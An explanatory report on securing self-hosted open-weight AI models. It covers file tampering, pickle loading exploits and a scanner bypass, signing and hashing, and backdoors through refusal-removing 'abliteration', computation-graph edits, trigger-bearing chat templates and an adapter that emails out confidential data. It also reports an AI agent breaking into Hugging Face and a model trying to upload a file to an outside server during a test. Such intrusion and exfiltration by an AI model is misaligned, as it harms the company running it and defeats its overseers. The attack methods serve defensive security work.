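# Securing open-weight models in enterprise infrastructure: file tampering, container permissions and access to inference servers

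## What an organisation takes on when it runs an open-weight model itself

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of them. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and models from the French company Mistral. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

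When a company buys access to a closed model, the provider handles nearly everything between the prompt and the answer. A company that downloads the weights has to do that work itself. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a briefing for corporate counsel by the law firm Cooley, lists duties that the company takes on, including controlling access, maintaining the machines, monitoring use, filtering inappropriate content, fixing vulnerabilities, and complying with privacy and breach-notification rules. The company may also lose the provider's promise to cover certain legal claims. In exchange, it can keep its prompts and data on machines it controls.

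Most of the recent interest in open-weight models is about cost. The consulting firm Capgemini surveyed 500 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. In *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*, Marchandon reported for Reuters in November 2026 that nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the next year. Only 259 executives answered that question, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026).

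Use of open-weight models has also grown. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that routes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments models read and write) in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. On OpenRouter, another gateway, open-weight models accounted for 72% of traffic in September 2026 but only 27% of spending, as Marchandon reports.

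The gateway figures are a poor guide to how many companies run models themselves. Requests sent through Vercel or OpenRouter usually go to a model hosted by a third company, so a firm can use open-weight models heavily without ever holding the model files. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, comes closer to running models itself. One of its directors says in the Infostart article that it built its own internal chat interface on open-weight models and keeps customer data out of closed external ones.

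### From a public repository to an answer

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer employees' questions about its contracts. An engineer picks a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and download models. The engineer downloads a model bundle, which contains other files besides the weights, though the weights are the largest part.

| Part of the bundle | What it does | What a change to it can do |
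|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Alter any answer, or add behaviour that appears only in chosen circumstances |
| Configuration | Describes the model's shape and default settings to the software that runs it | Break the model, shift its answers or, in some frameworks, point the software at extra code |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens, and turns the model's output back into text | Make the model read or write something other than what the user sees |
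| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the model's actual input | Insert instructions the user never sees |
| Code, in some bundles | Supports designs that standard software cannot yet run | Do anything the program that loads it has permission to do |

Tampering means changing any of these parts without authorisation. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) divides tampering into changes to the weights and changes to the code. This leaves out the chat template, which is neither weights nor code in the ordinary sense but can affect every answer.

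Several parties could have altered the bundle before the engineer saw it. The publisher, the repository or anyone who breaks into the repository can put up a new file under an old name. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running in an internal test with lowered safety requirements, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Outsiders can also publish malicious files without breaking in. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint Security warns of attackers who put malicious code into model repositories, and of hurried teams that download it without inspecting it.

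A model's publisher may not be its original developer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries. Each stage gives another party the chance to add something harmful and makes it harder to work out who did.

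The engineer next copies the bundle into the company's internal storage, and every server loads that copy. The publisher and the repository can no longer change it, but any person or program inside the company with permission to write to that storage can, and one swapped file then reaches every server. The company will often change the model on purpose too, by compressing the weights to fit cheaper chips or by training them further on its own documents, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces either a full new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights (often called a LoRA) that changes the base model's behaviour. The publisher's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, doesn't match the new files, so the company has to keep its own provenance, the record of where a file came from and who changed it.

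A model's weights need a program to load and run them. That program and the machine it runs on are together called the inference server. The program usually runs inside a container, a packaged process that shares its host's operating system but should have access only to what it is given. Large companies generally use software called Kubernetes to manage containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each container has a service account, the identity used to check what it is allowed to do. When the container starts, the server reads the bundle from storage and copies the weights into a graphics processor's memory.

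A bad model file can make the model give bad answers, but it can also run harmful code when a program loads it. Some weights are stored as pickles, a Python file format that can run code on loading, and some bundles include code of their own. The safetensors format holds only numbers and their description, so it removes the first risk but not the second. Any code that runs has the same permissions as the container. If the service account can only read one model from storage, the damage is limited. If it can also write to that storage, or read the passwords of other programs in the cluster, a single bad file can affect systems unrelated to AI. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs.

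Suppose an employee asks how much notice a supplier contract requires. The company's application adds its own instructions and the relevant pages of the contract, the chat template combines these into one text, the tokenizer turns the text into numbers, and the model produces an answer one token at a time. An engineer can change that answer without changing the weights. Entrepreneur's opinion piece *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, which praises the stability of open models, notes that compression, inference software, prompts and generation settings all affect results while the weights stay fixed. An outside attacker who can reach the server over the network can also send requests. If the server has a remote code execution flaw, which lets outsiders run their own commands on it, the attacker can also access whatever the server can reach.

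Finally, the application or the server logs the question, the answer and perhaps the contract pages. Engineers need logs to find faults, but these logs collect confidential text from across the company in one place, where people without access to the contract itself may be able to read its contents. Anyone who can edit the log can also remove the traces of an earlier change.

### What there is to protect

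The base weights are public, so a thief who copies them from the company's storage gains only a file that was free to download. Much existing security advice therefore fits badly. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, calls weights the "core intellectual property" of the systems that use them. For the deployment stage, it lists six controls on weights, including encryption, storage on secure servers and access for authorised staff only, and ties all six to model theft. This focus on theft is sensible for a developer whose business depends on keeping its weights secret, but a company running an unmodified public model gains nothing from hiding it.

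The list is still useful when the weights are public. RAND also notes that limits on access make manipulation less likely, and a longer list of controls from RAND adds isolated storage for weights, to protect against tampering as well as theft. The main concern with public weights is who can write to them, rather than who can read them as with secret weights. A company could let its whole staff read the base model without losing anything.

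The company first has to protect the integrity of the bundle, because every answer depends on it. Next, it has to protect its own fine-tuned weights and adapters. RAND's advice applies to these files as written, because nobody else has them and they may hold traces of the company's data, since models can memorise parts of their training data. AT&T, for example, fine-tunes open models on its own data. Prompts, answers and logs are confidential for the same reason the underlying documents are.

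The remaining two assets have little to do with the model. An inference server holds credentials, which are the passwords and keys it uses to reach storage, databases and other services. It also runs on expensive graphics processors, which an intruder can use to mine cryptocurrency or run models at the company's expense. Both assets are probably worth more to an ordinary criminal than anything in the bundle.

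### What the provider does and what the user does

The fullest attempt to divide the work is *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a paper Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published in October 2026. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper names 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and interaction between people and AI systems.

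Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports the paper's claim that open and closed models share many of the same underlying risks and differ mainly in who supplies the controls. A closed model often comes with guardrails and security monitoring that its provider runs, while an open-weight model often comes only as files. Anyone who holds those files can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and the original developer can no longer enforce safeguards on every copy.

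The publisher's share of the work is therefore small: testing the model, documenting it and signing the files, mostly before release. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for a file. Some publishers provide one. NVIDIA, for example, signs each model it packages for customers to run themselves, so that customers can detect changes before deployment. Testing looks weaker. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices it proposes for them. One family met all four, and most met none. A publisher could reasonably dispute these standards, which are the paper's own, but a company that assumes somebody upstream has tested its model for the risks peculiar to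 open weights will usually be wrong.

The rest is the responsibility of the company using the model. It should confirm that the file it received is the one the publisher released. If the model has no signature, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk. It should also filter the model's inputs and outputs, restrict access, limit the rate of requests and have people oversee the results. According to Help Net Security, the paper recommends several such layers because a company can update a filter quickly, while retrained weights may lag behind a new threat. After deployment, the company should watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it and newly reported vulnerabilities, and act on what it finds. The developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it for everyone at once, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody can recall an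 open-weight model from people who already have copies.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself has to add the safeguards it wants. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defence analyst on a network with no outside connection, where no provider filters what passes between the analyst and the model, and uses it to argue for training better refusals into the weights. Much of the public argument about open weights concerns a different problem, users who remove safeguards on purpose. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

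The October paper deals mainly with the model. Microsoft and NVIDIA plan later ones on the systems and applications around it, which leaves a good part of the path from storage to log to other advice, and that advice differs on where a company should put its effort first:

- Verify the file: load nothing until a signature or hash shows that the bundle is the one its publisher released.
- Distrust the model: even a genuine file may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input is present, so limit what the model can reach whatever the checks show.
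- Secure the server and its permissions: inference software has ordinary flaws, and patches, network limits and least privilege for containers will prevent more harm than any inspection of weights.
- Restrict the engineers: the people who can change weights, prompts and logs should get that power for a task and then lose it, in place of standing access, which is always on.
- Choose who hosts: decide first whether the model belongs in controlled infrastructure, meaning machines whose access, network and software the company itself governs, or with a provider that already does this work.

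## The case for verifying every model file before it is loaded

People who put verification first treat a model as a software dependency, a component that someone else wrote and the company's own programs rely on. Software teams already record the exact version and hash of each dependency, and their build tools reject anything that doesn't match. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues that models need this treatment even more than ordinary software does, because one compromised model can skew many decisions at once and its failures are subtle enough to go unnoticed for a long time.

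In their October 2026 paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that companies "establish provenance before behavior". Their reason, quoted by Help Net Security, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a company spent weeks testing a model for accuracy and safety but then served a different file, by mistake or through sabotage, its test results would not describe the model in use.

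The best recent example in support of this view is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. A company that had downloaded an unsigned model that week had little else to rely on. If the publisher had signed the model before uploading it, the company could have checked its own copy in a few minutes without waiting for Hugging Face to finish investigating.

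Verification is also easy, because the result is yes or no and nobody has to understand the weights. The same check covers tampering in the repository, on the network and in the company's own storage.

### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python carries them out one at a time as it reads the file. Some instructions tell Python to find a named function and call it, because certain objects can only be rebuilt that way. The format doesn't limit which functions can be called, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands while the model is loading. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, traditionally saves weights as a compressed archive with a pickle inside. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default allows only a short list of functions when it loads such a file, but older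 versions and other tools remain in use.

A scanner checks a model file for dangerous instructions without running them. Hugging Face uses a scanner called Picklescan, which compares the functions in a file against a blacklist. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that had got past Picklescan, and named the technique nullifAI. Both files opened a connection to the attacker's machine that let the attacker run commands on the victim's.

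The files were in 7z format instead of the ZIP format PyTorch normally uses, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The pickles inside were also broken, with harmful instructions at the beginning and corrupt data after them. Picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error but no warning. Python doesn't check the whole file first, so it ran the harmful instructions before it stopped at the corrupt data.

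ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact version. After the researchers damaged one byte near the end, Picklescan reported an error but did not identify the dangerous function. Loading the damaged file still wrote the text.

Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the firm's report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. The two models probably did little harm. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept, and PyTorch's default loading function can't open a 7z archive, so a victim would have had to unpack the files some other way. The weakness of blacklists matters more than these two files. Researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found more functions that could run code and were missing from Picklescan's list. F5 Labs, in research covered by Help Net Security, concludes that "repository-level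 scanning should not be treated as a guarantee of safety". Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but a clean result only means that the scanner found none of the threats it was designed to detect.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file contains no instructions to carry out, so loading it doesn't run code the way loading a pickle can. The description in each file gives only the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. Hugging Face developed the format in 2022 and made it the default in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A company can refuse pickles, and CoSAI gives such a ban as an example of a rule to enforce before deployment. If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it, but the conversion has to load the pickle once, so it should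 be done on an isolated machine with no credentials.

Other files in the bundle can still be harmful. The usual loading library doesn't run code from the bundle unless the user changes a setting, but publishers often instruct users to change it, and an engineer in a hurry will. The chat template is also a small program, with conditions and loops. Even if the software that runs it properly blocks access to the operating system, an attacker can use those conditions to add hidden text only to conversations that mention a certain word.

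An attacker broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset. According to the company, the dataset ran code on one of its machines through both a loading script that came with it and a template placed in a configuration file. Neither method needed a pickle file. Model bundles also contain scripts and configuration files, so a company that bans pickles but accepts everything else is still exposed to both methods.

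Safetensors also does not verify that a file contains the intended weights. An attacker can replace them with harmful weights and still produce a valid safetensors file.

### Getting the right file from the right publisher

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. An attacker can register a publisher name that differs from a well-known one by a letter or a hyphen, copy the real model's description and wait for someone to mistype or misread the publisher's name. No scanner will flag the files if they contain only altered weights.

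Old names are harder to guard against because the engineer makes no mistake. When a publisher deletes or renames its account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and publish a new model at the old address. Every script that still uses the address then fetches the new owner's files. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described registering abandoned names and getting its own code running on Google's and Microsoft's cloud AI platforms, whose catalogues still listed models under those names. Old addresses can stay in code unnoticed. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found 5,040 code repositories that referred to models already flagged as vulnerable.

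The defence is to pin the download to an exact revision. Hugging Face keeps each model under version control and gives every revision an identifier computed from its contents. Download tools fetch the latest revision unless told otherwise, so the same command can deliver different files on different days. If the engineer writes the identifier into the script, it downloads only that revision. Someone who takes over a model's old name can't produce a different model with the same identifier, so the download fails.

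Once a company pins a model, it stops receiving the publisher's corrections until somebody reviews them and moves the pin. Pinning also doesn't help an engineer who picked an impostor's model to begin with. The engineer still relies on the repository to send the right bytes for the identifier, so the company should check the bytes as well.

### Hashes, signatures and an internal registry

To let customers check the bytes, the publisher first computes a hash of every file in the bundle. SHA-256, the usual method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same result. The publisher then lists the hashes in a manifest. CoSAI recommends one manifest for the whole bundle, because customers would otherwise have to collect and match separate signatures for the weights, tokenizer and configuration. Since the manifest has a hash for each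 file, a customer can still check only the files it will use, which helps when a publisher offers the same model in several formats.

Hashes alone are not enough, because anyone who can replace a file can usually replace a list of hashes stored next to it. The publisher therefore signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a file changes its hash, and changing any hash on the list invalidates the signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced a standard for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, in June 2025. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that works on the security of shared software. The standard stores the list of hashes and the signature outside the model's own files, so it works with any weight format.

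Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a public signing service, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates that name the signer's login identity, such as a company email address. It also records each signing event in a public, append-only log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A publisher can monitor the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

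The company first checks a model when it enters the internal registry, the store of models approved for use. One machine downloads the pinned revision, verifies the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. The standard's own tool follows the same order, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*. The machine must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under their own name. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM address.

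Signing protects against a malicious or compromised repository altering a model only if the company rejects bundles that are unsigned or contain files not listed in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker can remove the signature or add a file, so CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" this risk holds only for companies that make both checks. The repository could also send an old version with known faults, whose signature is still valid, so the company needs the pinned revision as well.

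After approving a bundle, the company signs it with its own key. It must also sign any model it compresses or fine-tunes, because the publisher's signature no longer covers the changed files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the verifiability gap in the supply of compressed models. The company's signature can record who made the compressed copy and from which original, but an outsider can't confirm that the conversion was done honestly without repeating it. An adapter needs a record of its exact base model, since it would give different answers on a different one.

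Each server runs the second check just before it loads the model, this time against the company's signature. This catches files swapped inside the company's own storage. In an OpenSSF article, Mihai Maruseac of Google advises users to sign a model after training and "verify it every time you use it". The main reason to do so is the risk from insiders. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sacked an intern for sabotaging an AI project, and checking files only as they entered the company would not have stopped somebody who already worked there.

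| Check | What a pass proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for dangerous code | The scanner found nothing on its list | The code is new to the scanner, or hidden from it |
| Pinned revision | The repository is offering the revision the engineer chose | The engineer chose badly, or the repository sent other bytes |
| File hashes | The files match the list | Someone replaced the list along with the files |
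| Publisher's signature, on entry | The holder of the publisher's key or identity vouched for this bundle | A thief used the key, or the publisher's own model is harmful |
| Company's signature, at load | The files have not changed since the company approved them | The company approved a bad model, or something changes the weights later |

### Who signs today

NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Google has worked with OpenSSF on a signing prototype for Kaggle, its model repository. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many major publishers sign their models, and the practice looks far from standard. OpenSSF notes that repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers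 meant to release.

Encouragement alone may not persuade more publishers to sign their models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face with signing on three older repositories for ordinary software. Requiring signatures increased their number, and dedicated tools improved their quality. Publishers that began signing tended to continue, so the difficulty was getting them to start. Tools for signing models now exist, so the remaining step is to require signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA already signs its whole catalogue and would gain control of a much larger one, though it might not require other publishers to sign.

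For now, a company will often find that a model has no signature to check. It can record the hashes of its first download, compare them with any that the publisher lists elsewhere and sign the bundle with its own key. It can then detect later changes, but it can't show that the first download was genuine.

### How long a check takes

The main practical objection to checking a model at every load is the time it takes. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. If one processor core hashes 1.5 GB per second, which is a plausible speed, hashing the model takes about 93 seconds.

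Other estimates of hashing speed are both higher and lower than this. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. They also say that a single 100 GB model can take several minutes, which would be a slower rate.

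A 93-second delay matters little for a server that restarts once a week, but when a company adds servers to meet rising demand, employees have to wait, and engineers may be tempted to turn the check off. Some teams store the result of an earlier check instead, but Spoczynski and Melara point out that the stored result is out of date if someone changes the file afterwards.

The cheapest way to speed up verification is to hash files in parallel, which needs no special hardware. Large models usually arrive as dozens of files, so several processor cores can each hash a different file at once. Eight cores at the same speed would need about 12 seconds, provided that storage can deliver 12 GB per second. The server has to read the files anyway, so it can hash them as it reads them.

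Graphics processors can hash files even faster. Ordinary SHA-256 is sequential because each step needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) rearranges the work as a tree, cutting the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashing each one independently, and then hashing the results in pairs until one remains. A 140 GB model would give about 17 million blocks, and a graphics processor can work on thousands of them at once.

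Gan and Ghodsi tested models of up to 1.6 billion weights. The largest, GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the method. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, their fastest design was generally 11 to 269 times as fast. The highest figure was for SHA-3, a newer hash method. The gain is smaller for SHA-256 because ordinary processors have built-in instructions for it. The best SHA-256 result was 52 times as fast, on an A100 data-centre card. If that speedup carried over to the 140 GB example, hashing would take under two seconds instead of 93.

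The speedup might not carry over to the 70-billion-weight model, which is more than 40 times the size of the largest one tested and would have to be split across several cards. Copying the weights from storage would also still take time. Memory is less of a worry. One design in *Sentry* needs a second full copy of the model, but the fastest needed only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, report a similar speedup for a 100 GB model, from minutes to seconds.

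The tree's final hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a server can't compare it directly with a publisher's existing manifest. The company could run the slow SHA-256 check once, when the model enters the registry, then sign the tree hash for use in later, faster checks.

Hashing on the graphics processor also helps if an attacker swaps a file in the short time between a program checking it on disk and the inference server reading it again. *Sentry* hashes the weights after they reach the graphics processor's memory, so it would detect the swap. A company without such software can get much of the same benefit by making the storage read-only for everything except the approval process, or by loading the same bytes it hashed.

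### Signing only the weights

Many companies that verify models check only the largest files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (August 2026) tested what an attacker can do with the rest. The attacker republishes a genuine model with its weights unchanged but its wrapper and configuration file altered. The wrapper, which is the code that builds the model's input and tidies its output, contains a hidden marker, and the configuration contains values computed from the marker and from the wrapper's own text. When both match, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Each file looks fairly innocent alone, so the change is hard to find by inspecting them separately.

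Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen models using harmless changes, such as an added banner or disclaimer. In the five models they examined most closely, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence. It still appeared in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration. The drop is odd, because a signature on the weights shouldn't affect the other files. They attribute the variation to how the software displayed, parsed or filtered the output, so the figures are better read as evidence that partial signing failed to stop the attack than as a measure of how much it helped. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack by design, since any change to the wrapper breaks the signature.

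The attack in the study has two requirements that make it look less alarming. First, the company has to run a stranger's wrapper code, and someone who can supply code that a company runs can usually do worse than add a banner. Second, a secret key must be on the victim's server before the hidden behaviour switches on, so the attacker would need a way to put it there. The gap in coverage remains, but a company can close it with almost no extra work, because templates and configuration files are tiny next to the weights.

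Full signing works against this attack only if the company requires the original publisher's signature, because the attacker in this study republishes the model and could sign the whole altered bundle under another name.

### Changes after the model has loaded

Every check described so far ends when the weights reach memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed that an attacker can change the weights after that point. They adapted Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that a bit in a neighbouring row flips from 0 to 1 or back. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory. They produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, the card Gan and Ghodsi used for most of their measurements. A single well-placed flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

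One bit can do this much because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits. The computer subtracts 15 from the stored exponent to get the real one:

- A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so the stored exponent is 8, or 01000 in binary.
- Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11000, which is 24, so the real exponent becomes 9.
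- The weight is now 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655.

The flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, and one very large number among many small ones can dominate later calculations. Many language models use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, so the same flip would turn 0.01 into roughly 3 × 10³⁶.

Hashing the file on disk wouldn't reveal the flipped bit, because the file hasn't changed. Hashing the weights again in the graphics processor's memory would, and software like *Sentry* is fast enough for regular checks to be practical, though Gan and Ghodsi designed it to catch tampering before loading. The direct remedy is error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, it is optional, slows inference by up to about 10% and takes up around 6% of the memory. The attacker also has to run a program on the same graphics card as the victim,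 so a company that doesn't share its cards with strangers can treat this as a much smaller risk than someone replacing a file.

### Origin and behaviour

The largest limit on verification, however well a company carries it out, is that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, as CoSAI accepts. CoSAI suggests that publishers also sign statements about their models, such as a score on a particular test. The signature wouldn't prove that the statement was true, but a customer could be sure that the publisher had made it, and could stop trusting the publisher if it turned out to be false.

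If a model contained a backdoor, its publisher would sign it like any other release, whether or not they knew about the backdoor, and the model would pass every check on the way to the server. This matters less for ordinary software, because other people can read the source code and look for anything suspicious. Nobody can yet read billions of weights in the same way.

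## The case for treating even a verified model as untrusted

A correctly signed model may still be harmful, so some security teams assume that any model might act against the company running it and focus on limiting the damage it could do.

Even a genuine model can go wrong. Someone may have slipped harmful examples into its training data, which most publishers of open-weight models don't disclose. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, says users have no guarantee that the training process was sound. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) warns of employees who can change the weights before release.

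A model can also learn unsafe behavior by accident. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by asking it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that there could be as many as 100 a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week.

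Cohere sells competing models, and outside researchers doubted that the upload was espionage. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports their explanation that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if those environments saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model would have learned to do the same. The researchers also objected that Cohere steered the model in a follow-up test by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it. Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. The innocent explanation seems more likely, but it strengthens the case for limits, because if nobody tampered with the model, a signature from Alibaba would have been valid, and the upload could still have succeeded on a laptop with ordinary internet access.

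Limits outside the model work because a model only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A separate program reads the model's text and carries out any request to use a tool. A company can put limits in that program, in the operating system and on the network. These limits apply whatever the weights contain, without anyone having to understand them. For example, an agent can't upload a file from a machine that has no internet connection.

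### What someone with write access can change

The same limits apply to a model that someone altered after the company downloaded it. An intruder or employee with write access to the company's model storage can tamper with a model in several ways, some of which don't change the weights.

| Alteration | Access it needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a variant that no longer refuses requests | Permission to replace the stored model, or to change which model the server loads | The weight files, or only the server's settings |
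| Fine-tune in a backdoor | Influence over the training data, or permission to replace the stored model with a retrained copy | The weight files, or a new adapter |
| Edit a few weights directly | Permission to write to the weight files | A small part of the weights |
| Swap an adapter | Permission to write to adapter storage or, on some servers, to send a loading request | The adapter, while the base weights stay the same |
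| Edit the chat template | Permission to write to the stored bundle, or a repackaged copy that the company downloads | The template, which some formats keep in the same file as the weights |
| Alter the computation graph | Permission to write to a model file that contains the graph | The graph, while the weights stay the same |

Removing refusals takes little skill because other people have already done the work. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers find it by running a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones, averaging the internal numbers for each, and taking the difference. They then edit the weights to cancel that direction, a process known as abliteration. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, an October 2026 publication by the security company ProjectDiscovery, reports that abliterated versions of most popular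 open-weight models are on Hugging Face. An intruder could download one and put it in place of the approved model.

The charity Tech Against Terrorism compared the safeguards of open and closed models in a pilot benchmark. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the abliterated models, which had been modified to stop refusing requests, had almost no safeguards. Employees asking about supplier contracts might never notice if someone swapped their model for an abliterated one. The swap matters more when the assistant is open to the public, or to staff who might misuse it.

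In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) removed a model's refusals without changing its weights. They altered the computation graph, the list of mathematical operations that turns a model's input into its output. ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, stores this graph in the model file. The researchers added operations that check for a trigger phrase and cancel the refusal direction while the model is running if they find it. They also disguised the "if" step as a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in language models.

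The attack's success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Answers took only 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond response. A company that hashes only the weights would miss the change, so Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph. Safetensors files contain no graph, so a company that uses only safetensors gets its graph from the inference software, which an attacker would have to alter instead.

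A chat template is even easier to alter because it is ordinary text. Many companies run compressed models in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Developers often release only the full-size weights and volunteers make the GGUF version, so the company's copy may come from a stranger. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the added lines put a hidden instruction ahead of the company's own.

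Fogel and colleagues found in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026) that average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. In another test, the models put the attacker's web links in their answers more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no change. The wrong answers were also believable. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model said the priesthood, while one with an altered template said medicine.

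Filters on the user's message can't catch the hidden instruction, because the template adds it afterwards. The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated scans. But an engineer can read a template, unlike weights, so the remedy is simply to compare it with the original developer's version before using it.

An adapter is small like a template, but as hard to inspect as weights. In September 2026 Red Hat reproduced an attack published by the research group originsec. Red Hat's engineer trained a 35 MB adapter for a very small Qwen model in about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. Of the 270 training examples, 130 taught the model to email confidential drug research to an outside address before answering. The other 140 taught it to behave normally, including when it sent ordinary emails to colleagues.

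With the adapter loaded, the model leaked data on both test prompts that contained confidential research and behaved properly on the two that didn't. Four prompts are too few to give a success rate, and Red Hat sells the products it recommends as a defence. Still, the demonstration shows that a prompt's subject matter can trigger a backdoor without a secret phrase, so searching for suspicious keywords would find nothing here.

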